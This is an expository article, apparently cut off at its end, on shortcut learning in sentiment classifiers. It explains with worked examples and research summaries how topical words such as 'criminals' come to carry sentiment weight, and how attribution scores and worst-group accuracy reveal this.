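# Shortcut learning in sentiment classifiers: how topical words acquire sentiment and what token-level explanations show

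## Sentiment classifiers, shortcuts and word scores: the background

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of attitudes and feelings in text. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, dates the field to the turn of the century, when researchers began sorting customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, and that sorting is still what most people mean by the term. A program that does it is called a sentiment classifier. Modern classifiers mostly learn from examples. People label a large number of texts as positive or negative, and a training procedure finds wording that tends to occur with each label. Some of that wording has little to do with opinion. If reviews of crime films happen to be harsh, for example, a classifier may learn to treat the word "criminals" itself as negative. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

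In an invented example, a classifier trained on film reviews labels the sentence "The documentary follows two criminals who moved to Spain" negative, with a probability of 0.88. A second program divides the classifier's raw score of −2.0 among the nine words, giving −1.9 to "criminals" and −0.1 to the other eight together. Yet the sentence contains no praise or criticism, so it doesn't show whether the documentary is good or bad.

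### Topic, connotation and opinion

The sentence is partly about criminals, and the word "criminals" has unpleasant associations, but nothing in the sentence shows whether the writer liked the documentary. A classifier that labels it "negative" confuses the topic and the word's associations with the writer's opinion, as people also do.

Mohammad distinguishes words whose core meaning includes a positive or negative value, such as "good" and "terrible", from words that only have positive or negative associations, or connotations. "Party" has pleasant connotations, while "slave" and "death" have unpleasant ones. A sentiment word, such as "excellent" or "boring", usually expresses an opinion. A topical word indicates what a text is about and does not itself state the writer's opinion, though it can have a strong connotation ("criminals") or hardly any ("Spielberg").

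Connotation is still some evidence of opinion. Someone who writes "He started a war" probably disapproves, and *An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (2014) includes a rule for that inference. An explicit statement to the contrary cancels it, as when the writer is an arms dealer who says he is glad of the war. In Mohammad's harder example, Sarah says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but Sarah may be a newsreader, so developers have to decide in advance whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral.

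In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) showed how much that decision matters by asking people to mark the sentiment of newspaper quotations. At first the annotators agreed on fewer than half. When told to mark only the sentiment towards the quotation's target, and to keep it separate from good or bad news, they agreed on up to 60%. The final annotation of 1,592 quotations added rules against interpreting or using background knowledge, and agreement averaged 81%. About two thirds of the quotations on which annotators agreed expressed no sentiment.

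A word's sentiment can also change with context. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) had the same readers judge a word alone and then inside sentences. Context changed the broad judgment (positive, negative, both or neither) in 56.8% of cases, against 19.9% for control words. Because they had picked words likely to shift, the 56.8% figure doesn't estimate how often English words shift in general. Still, the result suggests that a fixed score for "criminals" is a poor guide to what any particular sentence expresses.

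### From labelled texts to a probability

A classifier first cuts a text into tokens, the units it reads, each a word or part of a word. The simplest design then counts them. In the version that Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use to introduce the problem, every word *w* in the vocabulary has a weight θ_w, and the classifier multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs, x_w, and adds up the results:

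z = Σ θ_w x_w

The sum z is the logit, the raw score. Above zero it means positive, below zero negative. A standard formula turns it into the probability that the text is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 for positive. The logit of −2.0 in the constructed case gives 0.12 for positive and 0.88 for negative. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled texts to lower a penalty that grows when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The training procedure uses only the texts and their labels, with no information about which words express opinions.

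Neural networks such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many studies in this field use, replace the single weight for each token with a long list of numbers. They pass these lists through many layers, so the effect of "criminals" can depend on the words around it. The output is again logits and probabilities.

A two-class task allows only the labels positive and negative, so neither is correct for the sentence about the documentary. A probability near 0.5 would be the natural response, though it would not quite mean "neutral", since a review that mixed praise and complaint equally could produce it too. In the constructed case, the classifier's confidence needs explaining more than its choice of label.

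A three-class task adds a neutral class. The classifier now computes one logit per class, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by their total. For example, made-up logits of −0.5 for negative, 1.5 for neutral and −1.0 for positive would give probabilities of about 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07. In this task the sentence does have a correct label, neutral, which means that human annotators judge it to express no positive or negative sentiment. Labelling it "negative" is therefore a mistake.

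### The texts and who labelled them

Three datasets recur in the research, and their labels do not all mean the same thing.

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They split short excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into 11,855 sentences, split those into 215,154 distinct phrases, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The labels therefore record how a passage strikes a reader. The reviewer's own rating of the film had been an unreliable guide to this. For example, an excerpt that called a film "empty and unsatisfying" counted as favourable because the full review gave the film three stars out of five.

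The "2" stands for two classes, the form in which *GLUE* (2018), a widely used collection of language tests, adopted the data. This version leaves out the neutral sentences. In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2020) counts 8,544 training sentences, of which 1,624 are neutral, leaving 6,920. *Sentiment Analysis through LLM Negotiations* (2023) reports a much larger training set of 67,349 examples, which must include phrases because the treebank has fewer sentences than that. Including phrases matters for topical words because the raters saw phrases without their surroundings. In the first training sentence that Potts prints, "Arnold" and "Schwarzenegger" are each labeled neutral, but the two words together are labeled negative, probably because of what the raters associated with the name.

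The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, not from later annotation. A review is negative if the reviewer gave the film 4 out of 10 or less and positive at 7 or more, and the set leaves out everything in between (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011, notes to the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*). *Deep Learning-based Sentiment Classification* (2023) gives an average length of 230 words for IMDB reviews, against 18 for SST-2 sentences. A single topical word is presumably more likely to change the predicted sentiment of an 18-word sentence than that of a review with dozens of sentiment words.

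The tweets come from SemEval-2017, part of a recurring language analysis contest, and are labelled positive, neutral or negative. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019) lists 50,333 English tweets for training (19,902 positive, 22,591 neutral, 7,840 negative) and 12,284 for testing. These texts are also short, since Twitter still capped messages at 140 characters when the test set was collected. At least five people annotated each new tweet for its overall sentiment and its sentiment towards a given topic. For the topic label, annotators were told to judge the opinion expressed, not whether the events were good or bad. The overall label, which the three-class task uses, was looser. In one sample annotation, an Arabic tweet reporting that refugees face difficulties is neutral towards refugees but weakly negative overall. Some of the confusion between bad news and bad opinion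 is thus already in the labels, and training rewards a classifier for reproducing it.

Rosenthal and colleagues also note that political scientists, economists and market researchers mostly want to know the overall share of tweets for or against something, and that errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such a figure. Errors caused by a topical word all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. If a classifier treated the word "refugees" as negative in itself, its tally of opinion about refugees would partly measure how often people used the word.

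### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and scores for single words

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses them on a beach because it relies on the grass. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, count a rule as a shortcut if it fails after even a slight change in the data. They cite BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, which largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10".

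A shortcut is a property of the classifier, while a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a classifier can meet such a correlation in training and make little use of it. As a working definition, a link between a feature and a label is spurious if it holds in the data but changing the feature alone would not change the correct label. Wang and Culotta's example is "Spielberg". Many reviews that contain the name are favourable because many of the director's films are well liked, but replacing it with another director's name would not make a favourable review unfavourable. The exact boundary is disputed, and "criminals" is a less clear case than "Spielberg" because of its connotation.

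To find out whether a classifier relies on such a word, researchers often compute attribution scores, which give each token a number for its share in one prediction, like the −1.9 for "criminals". *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial from the software company Seldon, runs a smaller relative of BERT on the sentence "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you". The model labels the sentence negative. The tutorial's scores measure support for whichever label the model chose, so "dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one. In the constructed case, by contrast, a minus sign means a push towards the negative label.

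The many methods for computing these scores can disagree badly. Bastings and colleagues show the results of four common methods on one BERT model and one SST-2 sentence containing the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the model had attached sentiment to actors' names would not have known what to conclude.

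### Why held-out accuracy hides a shortcut

Researchers usually test a classifier by dividing the labelled texts at random, training it on one part and measuring its accuracy on the other. This detects a classifier that has merely memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random division puts the same correlations into both parts.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the point with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the positions changed. Accuracy on test pictures that follow the training arrangement therefore can't show whether a network has learned shape or position.

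Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a single word. Suppose, in another constructed example, that 200 of 10,000 reviews contain "criminals", and that 160 of those are negative and 40 positive. A random test set of 1,000 will have about 20 reviews with the word, 16 negative and 4 positive. A classifier that labels all 20 negative gets every positive review containing the word wrong, but this adds only 4 mistakes. If it also errs on 5% of the other 980 reviews, it makes 53 mistakes, for an accuracy of 94.7%. A classifier that does not use the word and errs on 5% of all reviews scores 95.0%. Chance variation between test sets of this size is about 0.7 percentage points, so the 0.3-point difference would go unnoticed.

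Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, produced a much larger gap on purpose. They inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rose with the star rating, from zero at one star to 100% at five. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. Hardly any word follows the ratings so closely in ordinary reviews, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen with them. Still, the accuracy on reviews with the original pattern gave no indication that it would fall so far when the pattern was reversed.

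Deliberately separating the training and test sets helps a little. The IMDB test set contains no films from the training set, so a classifier can't improve its test score by memorising the names of a particular film's characters. It can still use words that appear across many films, such as "criminals". The SemEval organisers likewise chose new topics for their test tweets.

A more direct remedy is to report accuracy separately for each combination of label and suspect feature. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. In the constructed example it is zero, for positive reviews containing "criminals". Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on photographs in which water birds mostly appeared against water and land birds against land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy, but 60.0% in its worst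 group. They also tested BERT on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a task in which words like "never" are correlated with contradiction. BERT averaged 82.5%, but 65.7% in its worst group.

Even worst-group accuracy depends on which examples make up the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a training method whose worst-group accuracy was slightly better than a competing method's on the original data, but dropped by about 34.7% when the composition of the minority group changed. Someone also has to identify the suspect feature before the groups can be defined. For "criminals", developers need a reason to suspect the word, which they hope to get from attribution scores.

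## How co-occurrence becomes a weight on a word

For a simple enough classifier, one can calculate by hand the weight that training will give to "criminals". A new constructed corpus has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and "criminals" occurs in 80 of them, 60 negative and 20 positive. The classifier's only parameter is θ, the weight for the presence of that word, so it has no intercept (a constant added to every score). A review without the word gets a logit of 0 and therefore a probability of 0.5, which is about right in a balanced corpus. A review with the word gets a logit of θ, whatever else it contains.

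Training usually minimises the logistic loss, which for each review is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The gradient is the slope of the total loss as one weight changes. If y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, the gradient for a word *w* is

Σ (p − y), summed over the reviews that contain *w*.

Each term is the classifier's error on one review, the predicted value minus the actual one. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weight a small step against the gradient and then repeats the calculation. At θ = 0 every review has p = 0.5, so the 60 negative reviews contribute +0.5 each and the 20 positive ones −0.5 each. The sum is +20, and the weight falls. It stops falling when the errors cancel:

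80p − 20 = 0, so p = 0.25 and θ = ln(0.25/0.75) = ln(20/60) = −1.10

The word alone now gives a 25% probability of positive, which is the share of positive reviews among those that contain it. "Dreadful" would get the same weight from the same counts. The number of reviews does not affect the weight, so a word that occurred in four reviews, three of them negative, would also get −1.10. The weight of a word that occurred only in negative reviews would fall without limit.

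Weights of this size are common in real classifiers of the same type. Wang and Culotta trained one on 10,662 sentences from film reviews and found 366 words with weights above 1.0 or below −1.0, a range that would narrowly include "criminals" at −1.10. "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than "failure".

### The errors that sentiment words leave

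A real classifier also has weights for words like "boring" and "excellent", which make "criminals" only partly redundant. The error p − y depends on every word in the review, so once "boring" has pushed p close to 0 in a negative review, that review adds almost nothing to the gradient for "criminals". But some reviews express their opinion through irony, a rare adjective or a misspelled word, for which the classifier has no useful weight. The errors on those reviews stay large, and "criminals" keeps gaining weight from them.

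To put numbers on this, suppose that the classifier has already learned a weight of −3 for negative sentiment words and +3 for positive ones, and that these weights stay fixed while "criminals" starts from zero. The outcome depends on how many of the 80 reviews contain a sentiment word that matches their label (constructed figures):

| Reviews with a matching sentiment word | Gradient for "criminals" at the start | Final weight of "criminals" |
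|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | −1.10 |
| 60 (45 negative, 15 positive) | 6.4 | −0.91 |
| All 80 | 1.9 | −0.58 |

In the last row, "criminals" takes on negative weight even though every review contains a reliable sentiment word, because a weight of −3 leaves p at 0.047 in a negative review rather than 0. These small errors outnumber the opposite ones in positive reviews by three to one, and they cancel only after "criminals" has taken on some negative weight. In actual training, all the weights change together. If the sentiment weights grew to ±5, the starting gradient for "criminals" would shrink to about 0.3, so its weight would change more slowly but in the same direction.

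Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) produced a much more extreme case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples of 300 numbers each. One number always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, matched it in only 90% of the examples but was ten times as large. The other 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time.

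They attribute this to the logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. It eventually approaches the rule that separates the two classes with the smallest weights for a given margin. A feature that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight, so the shortcut needs little weight, and the model can get the exceptions right by memorising their noise. The proof requires exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the examples, but a quarter of the reviews containing "criminals" are exceptions. It also assumes that one feature predicts the class perfectly, which is hardly ever true of film reviews. Still, it shows that a sentiment word does not automatically displace a topical one, however well it predicts the class.

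### How a penalty on large weights spreads them

Rare words can get very large weights, so developers usually penalise the size of the weights, which is called regularisation. The most common version, the ridge or L2 penalty, adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss.

Suppose the word "gang" occurs in the same 80 reviews as "criminals". Only the sum of the two weights then affects the predictions, so −1.10 and 0 fit the data just as well as −0.55 and −0.55. The squares add to 1.21 in the first case and 0.605 in the second, so the penalty favours an equal split.

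A sentiment word and a topical word also share weight this way. If "boring" has a weight of −3 and "criminals" has a weight of 0, changing them to −2.5 and −0.5 leaves the logit of a review with both words at −3 and cuts the sum of squares from 9 to 6.5. The change makes the fit worse on reviews that contain only one of the two words, so the more often they occur together, the more weight they share.

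Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked this out for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number and its loss is the squared error. Their data have a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. They measure reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core with one from an unrelated example and checking whether the output still follows the original label. For "criminals", this would mean keeping the word and replacing the rest of the review. They prove that reliance is zero on average when there are enough data and no penalty. Adding a penalty makes reliance positive, and it rises with the penalty until the penalty is so strong that it shrinks the model's whole output.

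They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance on correlated words still rises with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out reviews would therefore choose some of this reliance without knowing it.

The zero result for regression seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied on the shortcut. The different losses probably explain this. Squared error penalizes a score that overshoots its target, while the logistic loss keeps falling as the score for the correct label grows. This explanation fits Puli and colleagues' proof that, in their setting, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the perfect feature. Sentiment classifiers generally use the logistic loss or its multiclass version, so Puli and colleagues' finding of shortcut reliance is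 more relevant to them.

### From a weight to a vector

In a neural network, training moves the whole vector for "criminals", the list of numbers that represents the token. The simplest neural classifier averages the vectors of a review's *n* tokens and multiplies the average by a learned vector **u** to get the logit. The gradient for the vector of a word *w* is then

Σ (p − y) **u** / n, again summed over the reviews that contain *w*.

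The errors are the same as before, but each now multiplies the direction **u**, along which the classifier separates positive from negative. Early in training, the errors for "criminals" have a positive sum, and so do the errors for "boring", so both word vectors move in the direction of −**u**. After enough steps, the vectors share a large component in that direction, even if they started far apart.

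Models like BERT have many layers between the vectors and the logit, so this derivation can only suggest what happens in them. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for the movement directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They took a sample of 50,000 Amazon product reviews and filtered it so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text, by training it further on these labelled reviews.

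Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers fed the model each of the 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded the average output of the last layer as that token's vector. The nearest neighbours of "movie" are the tokens whose vectors point in the direction most similar to its own. They did the same for "spielberg" with a model trained on unfiltered SST-2. In that dataset, 92% of the texts containing the name were positive, which would give it a weight of about +2.4 in the one-word model above.

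| Token | Some nearest neighbours before | Some nearest neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |
| spielberg | spiel, spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, dedicated, rising, freedom |

To measure the change, Chew and colleagues compared the outputs of a reference classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, for a token's 100 old neighbours and its 100 new ones. For "movie", the average difference was 67.4 points out of 100. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on unfiltered reviews instead, the difference was 0.09 points. The model trained on filtered reviews correctly classified 95.7% of test reviews filtered in the same way, but only 53.3% of unfiltered ones that contained "book" or "movie". The model trained on unfiltered reviews scored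 95.6%.

A perfect correlation between a common word and a label is unrealistic, so they also tried correlations of 90% and 80%. "Movie" still drifted towards negative words and "book" towards positive ones, though less clearly. "Criminals", at 75%, is just below the range they tested.

The lists of neighbours are weaker evidence than they look. The final step of the classifier reads the output of the last layer, and fine-tuning arranges that layer so that inputs with the same predicted label lie close together. Finding "movie" among negative words there partly restates that the model labels the lone word "movie" negative. Chew and colleagues got better evidence of the cause from a separate run, in which they froze the language model and trained only the final step. Accuracy on the unfiltered reviews with "book" or "movie" was then 77.3% instead of 53.3%, so the movement of the vectors accounts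 for much of the lost accuracy. The frozen model still did worse than one trained on unfiltered reviews, so the final step also learned some of the correlation by itself.

### Words that inherit the effect

In the one-word model, a low weight for "criminals" has no effect on "gangsters". In a neural network, learning about "criminals" can also affect how the model treats "gangsters". A pre-trained model starts with similar vectors for words of similar meaning, so a rule that separates "criminals" from neutral words will tend to put "gangsters" on the same side as "criminals".

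The clearest evidence comes from another version of Zhou and colleagues' experiment with "honestly" in Yelp reviews, described in the previous section. They opened every review with "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city, and made countries more likely at higher star ratings. They trained BERT with 150 countries and 60 cities and tested it with 46 other countries and 40 other cities. Accuracy was 65.0% when the test reviews followed the same pattern and 38.1% when they followed the reverse. That drop of 27 points matches the one for "honestly". BERT had not seen any of the test names in this role, so it must have learned something about countries and cities in general.

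Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, found a similar effect in ordinary data. After they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Amazon shoe reviews, the vectors of words for the same concept (size, colour or style) formed clusters. In IMDB reviews, where texts that mention music are mostly positive, a mention of music raised accuracy on positive reviews, relative to negative ones, by 12.1 percentage points. Masking the ten words most closely tied to music reduced this only to 8.3. Across eight such concepts, masking lowered the average bias from 4.9 points to about 4.4, and the bias grew for colour words, which suggests that the shortcut depends on more than a handful of words.

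However, a word doesn't always inherit sentiment from its neighbours. In Chew and colleagues' list, "film" is the first neighbour of "movie" before fine-tuning, yet when training made "movie" strongly negative, the score for "film" stayed at 0.03. This is probably because many Amazon reviews contain "film" without "movie", and the filter had left both positive and negative ones among them. The classifier could therefore learn about "film" directly, whereas Zhou and colleagues' classifier had no evidence about the new place names. If that is right, a classifier that has learned to treat "criminals" as negative is most likely to extend this to related words that are rare or absent in its training reviews.

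### Which cues a network learns first

Counts alone don't determine which of several cues a network will rely on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. The word "criminals" has a predictivity of 0.75 among the reviews that contain it. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

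They built artificial datasets with two cues. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was at most as reliable. They then made the shortcut more available by scaling it up, which is roughly like repeating it many times in the input. They compared the networks with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, since even that classifier makes some use of a correlated cue. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more available one more than the optimal classifier did. If the difference in availability was large enough, the networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew as the researchers added layers.

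Linear models showed almost no such bias, and Hermann and colleagues prove that in an idealised two-layer network it appears only with a nonlinear step between the layers. Word-count classifiers could still be vulnerable, because Puli and colleagues' linear model did favour a scaled-up shortcut. However, that model also had 298 noise features it could use to memorise the exceptions, while Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two cues.

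The experiments used lists of numbers and images, so applying their results to text takes some guesswork. "Criminals" is probably a highly available cue because it is a plain word, a review of a crime film may repeat it, and related words usually accompany it. By contrast, a model must combine several words to interpret "not nearly as bad as I had feared". For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a related 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a model's decisions depends on both how easy the feature is to extract after pre-training and the evidence for it during fine-tuning. The availability of "criminals" would then be partly fixed before fine-tuning on labelled reviews begins.

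*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are not fully independent.

The order in which a network learns cues matters because the gradient depends on prediction errors. Once one cue makes the predictions for most examples roughly right, the errors on those examples are small and drive little further learning of other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it by training a network with 500 hidden units to classify points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that one coordinate was enough to separate the classes, the network did not use the other. Longer training and several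 kinds of regularisation did not change this.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this idea for a network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. The label in their model depends on two features in combination, and neither is informative alone. Negation is roughly similar, since "not" reverses the value of the word it applies to. They then add a simple feature that agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns this feature first and exponentially fast, which hinders it from learning the combination. By the time it would have learned the combination without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to zero on those that don't.

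That result holds only if the exceptions become vanishingly rare. For "criminals", the share of exceptions is fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that in this case the network eventually learns the real signal while still keeping the shortcut.

A condition in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a sense of what a weaker correlation requires. In an idealised network, the spurious feature is the faster one to learn early in training if

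β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature. If α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, it is 0.75 for "criminals" and the factor in brackets is 0.5. The topical cue would have to be more than twice as strong as the genuine one to win the race.

The training algorithm also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. On artificial data with complex core features and simple spurious ones, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that a network trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious features. One trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the core features and was more accurate on test data. Developers usually fine-tune models like BERT with a variant of Adam, so results about SGD may overstate the problem for sentiment classifiers. However, switching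 to Adam did not help in *Gradient Starvation*, and Chew and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained with the default settings of a library that uses a variant of Adam, still dropped to 53.3%.

### Whether larger models do better

A few years ago, larger models seemed to make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models with more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women, and gave extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, and the largest ones misclassified more than 60%. Without the extra weight, error on the worst group was high at every size.

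Sagawa and colleagues argue that a small model can't memorise the exceptions, so it has to find a rule that also covers them. A large model can memorise them, and training favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. If the classifier treats "criminals" as negative, it only has to memorise the 20 positive reviews that contain the word, which may be fewer than a rule based on noisy sentiment words would leave. In their simulations, the harm from using a larger model disappeared when the groups were equally large.

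Later theory has revised this account. Puli and colleagues' model learned a shortcut with 300 weights and 1,000 examples, so a shortcut doesn't require more parameters than examples. Bombari and Mondelli suggest another way a surplus of parameters contributes. They prove that a simple kind of overparameterised network behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the developer has set no penalty. Overparameterisation would then spread weight onto correlated features, as the penalty does with "boring" and "criminals".

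The recent evidence on scale is mostly about images. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 models that process both images and text. Where only model size differed, larger models gained 2.6% on a standard image test but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on images with several misleading cues. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness better than model size did. For text, Zhou and colleagues compared BERT with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not always more robust to their planted shortcuts. Those models are small by current standards and also differ in pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show how the largest language models would behave after the same fine-tuning.

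## When a link between a word and a label is an error

In the one-word model, "criminals" and "dreadful" would get the same weight if each occurred in 60 negative and 20 positive reviews, but most people would call only the weight of "criminals" a mistake. The counts alone don't show which weight is mistaken. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) distinguishes three ways researchers use "spurious correlation": for a correlation that exists for no good reason, for one that fails in new contexts, and for any correlation between a single word and a label. By the third definition, the weight of "dreadful" is a mistake too.

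### The case against every single-word correlation

That definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that people understand language by combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole. Their example is "amazing". A film review that contains the word is probably favourable, but a competent reader wouldn't judge the review by that word alone, because people also use it after "not", or sarcastically, as in "It's amazing that anyone paid for this".

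They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes one label likelier than another. With two labels, this means

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5 for every word *i*,

where x_i is 1 if the text contains the word and y is 1 if the text is positive. In data that meet this condition, a classifier can beat guessing only by using combinations of words. Gardner and colleagues treat a reliable departure from 0.5 as an artifact, a trace of how people wrote or collected the texts.

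They accept that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful to a developer who only wants accurate labels for film reviews. They intend their condition for researchers who want to know whether a system understands how language expresses sentiment.

### How biased collection skews the counts

Gardner and colleagues also model how a dataset comes to violate the condition. In their model, a collector draws texts from an unbiased source, in which half of the texts containing a given word have each label. Whenever a text has both the word and one particular label, the collector discards it with probability *r* and draws another. Nobody collects data exactly this way, but the procedure approximates the result of many kinds of bias.

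Half of the texts with the word have the favoured label, and the collector keeps them all. Of the other half, a fraction 1 − r survives. The share of the favoured label among the texts that remain is therefore

p = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Without bias, r is 0 and p is 0.5. As r approaches 1, so does p. For "criminals" the favoured label is negative and p is 0.75, which gives r = 2/3. It is as if the collector had found 60 negative and 60 positive reviews containing the word and thrown away 40 of the positive ones.

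A share of 75% could also be a coincidence. To check, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test statistic,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of texts with the word. For "criminals" this is 0.25 / √(0.25/80) = 4.47. If a developer had suspected this one word in advance, any value above 2.33 would be significant at the 0.01 level. But in a search through a whole vocabulary, some words will look biased by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide the 0.01 by the number of words tested. They tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With that many words the cut-off is about 4.96, and "criminals" just misses it.

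If 240 negative and 80 positive reviews contained the word, z would be 8.94, well above the cut-off, but the word's weight would still be −1.10. A correlation with a large z is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be weak. For example, a word that occurred in 10,000 reviews would exceed the cut-off if 52.5% of them had the same label. In SNLI, the words with the highest scores for the "neither" label were "for" and "to".

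Collecting more reviews from the same source doesn't remove the bias. The standard error of the share falls from 4.8 percentage points with 80 reviews to 0.5 with 8,000, but the share settles at 75% because each new review has passed through the same filter. The larger dataset also yields more words that exceed the cut-off. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on 24% of the SNLI data, they found far fewer such words. Recruiting more people to write or label texts helps if their habits differ, since the differences tend to cancel out, but not with habits they share, such as prejudices or responses to the same instructions.

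Even slight correlations affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. They point out that a single word is an odd input for this task. The model may therefore treat the same words differently within sentences.

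### Pizza and sushi

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations have different causes and that only some of them are worth removing. The argument uses an artificial language in which every sentence has three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. "The pizza was delicious" is one example. By construction, the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. The probabilities of the four combinations of food and sentiment are:

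| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the food correlates with the sentiment. At α = 0.5, 75% of the sentences about sushi are negative, the same share as for "criminals". Yet replacing "sushi" with "pizza" in "The sushi was disappointing" leaves the sentence negative. So a word can predict the label even though replacing it would leave the label the same.

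A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without predicting its label. Suppose half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb, and "delicious" appears as often in "wasn't delicious" as in "was delicious". Then neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the label on its own. The verbs and adjectives satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition, although changing either one reverses the sentiment.

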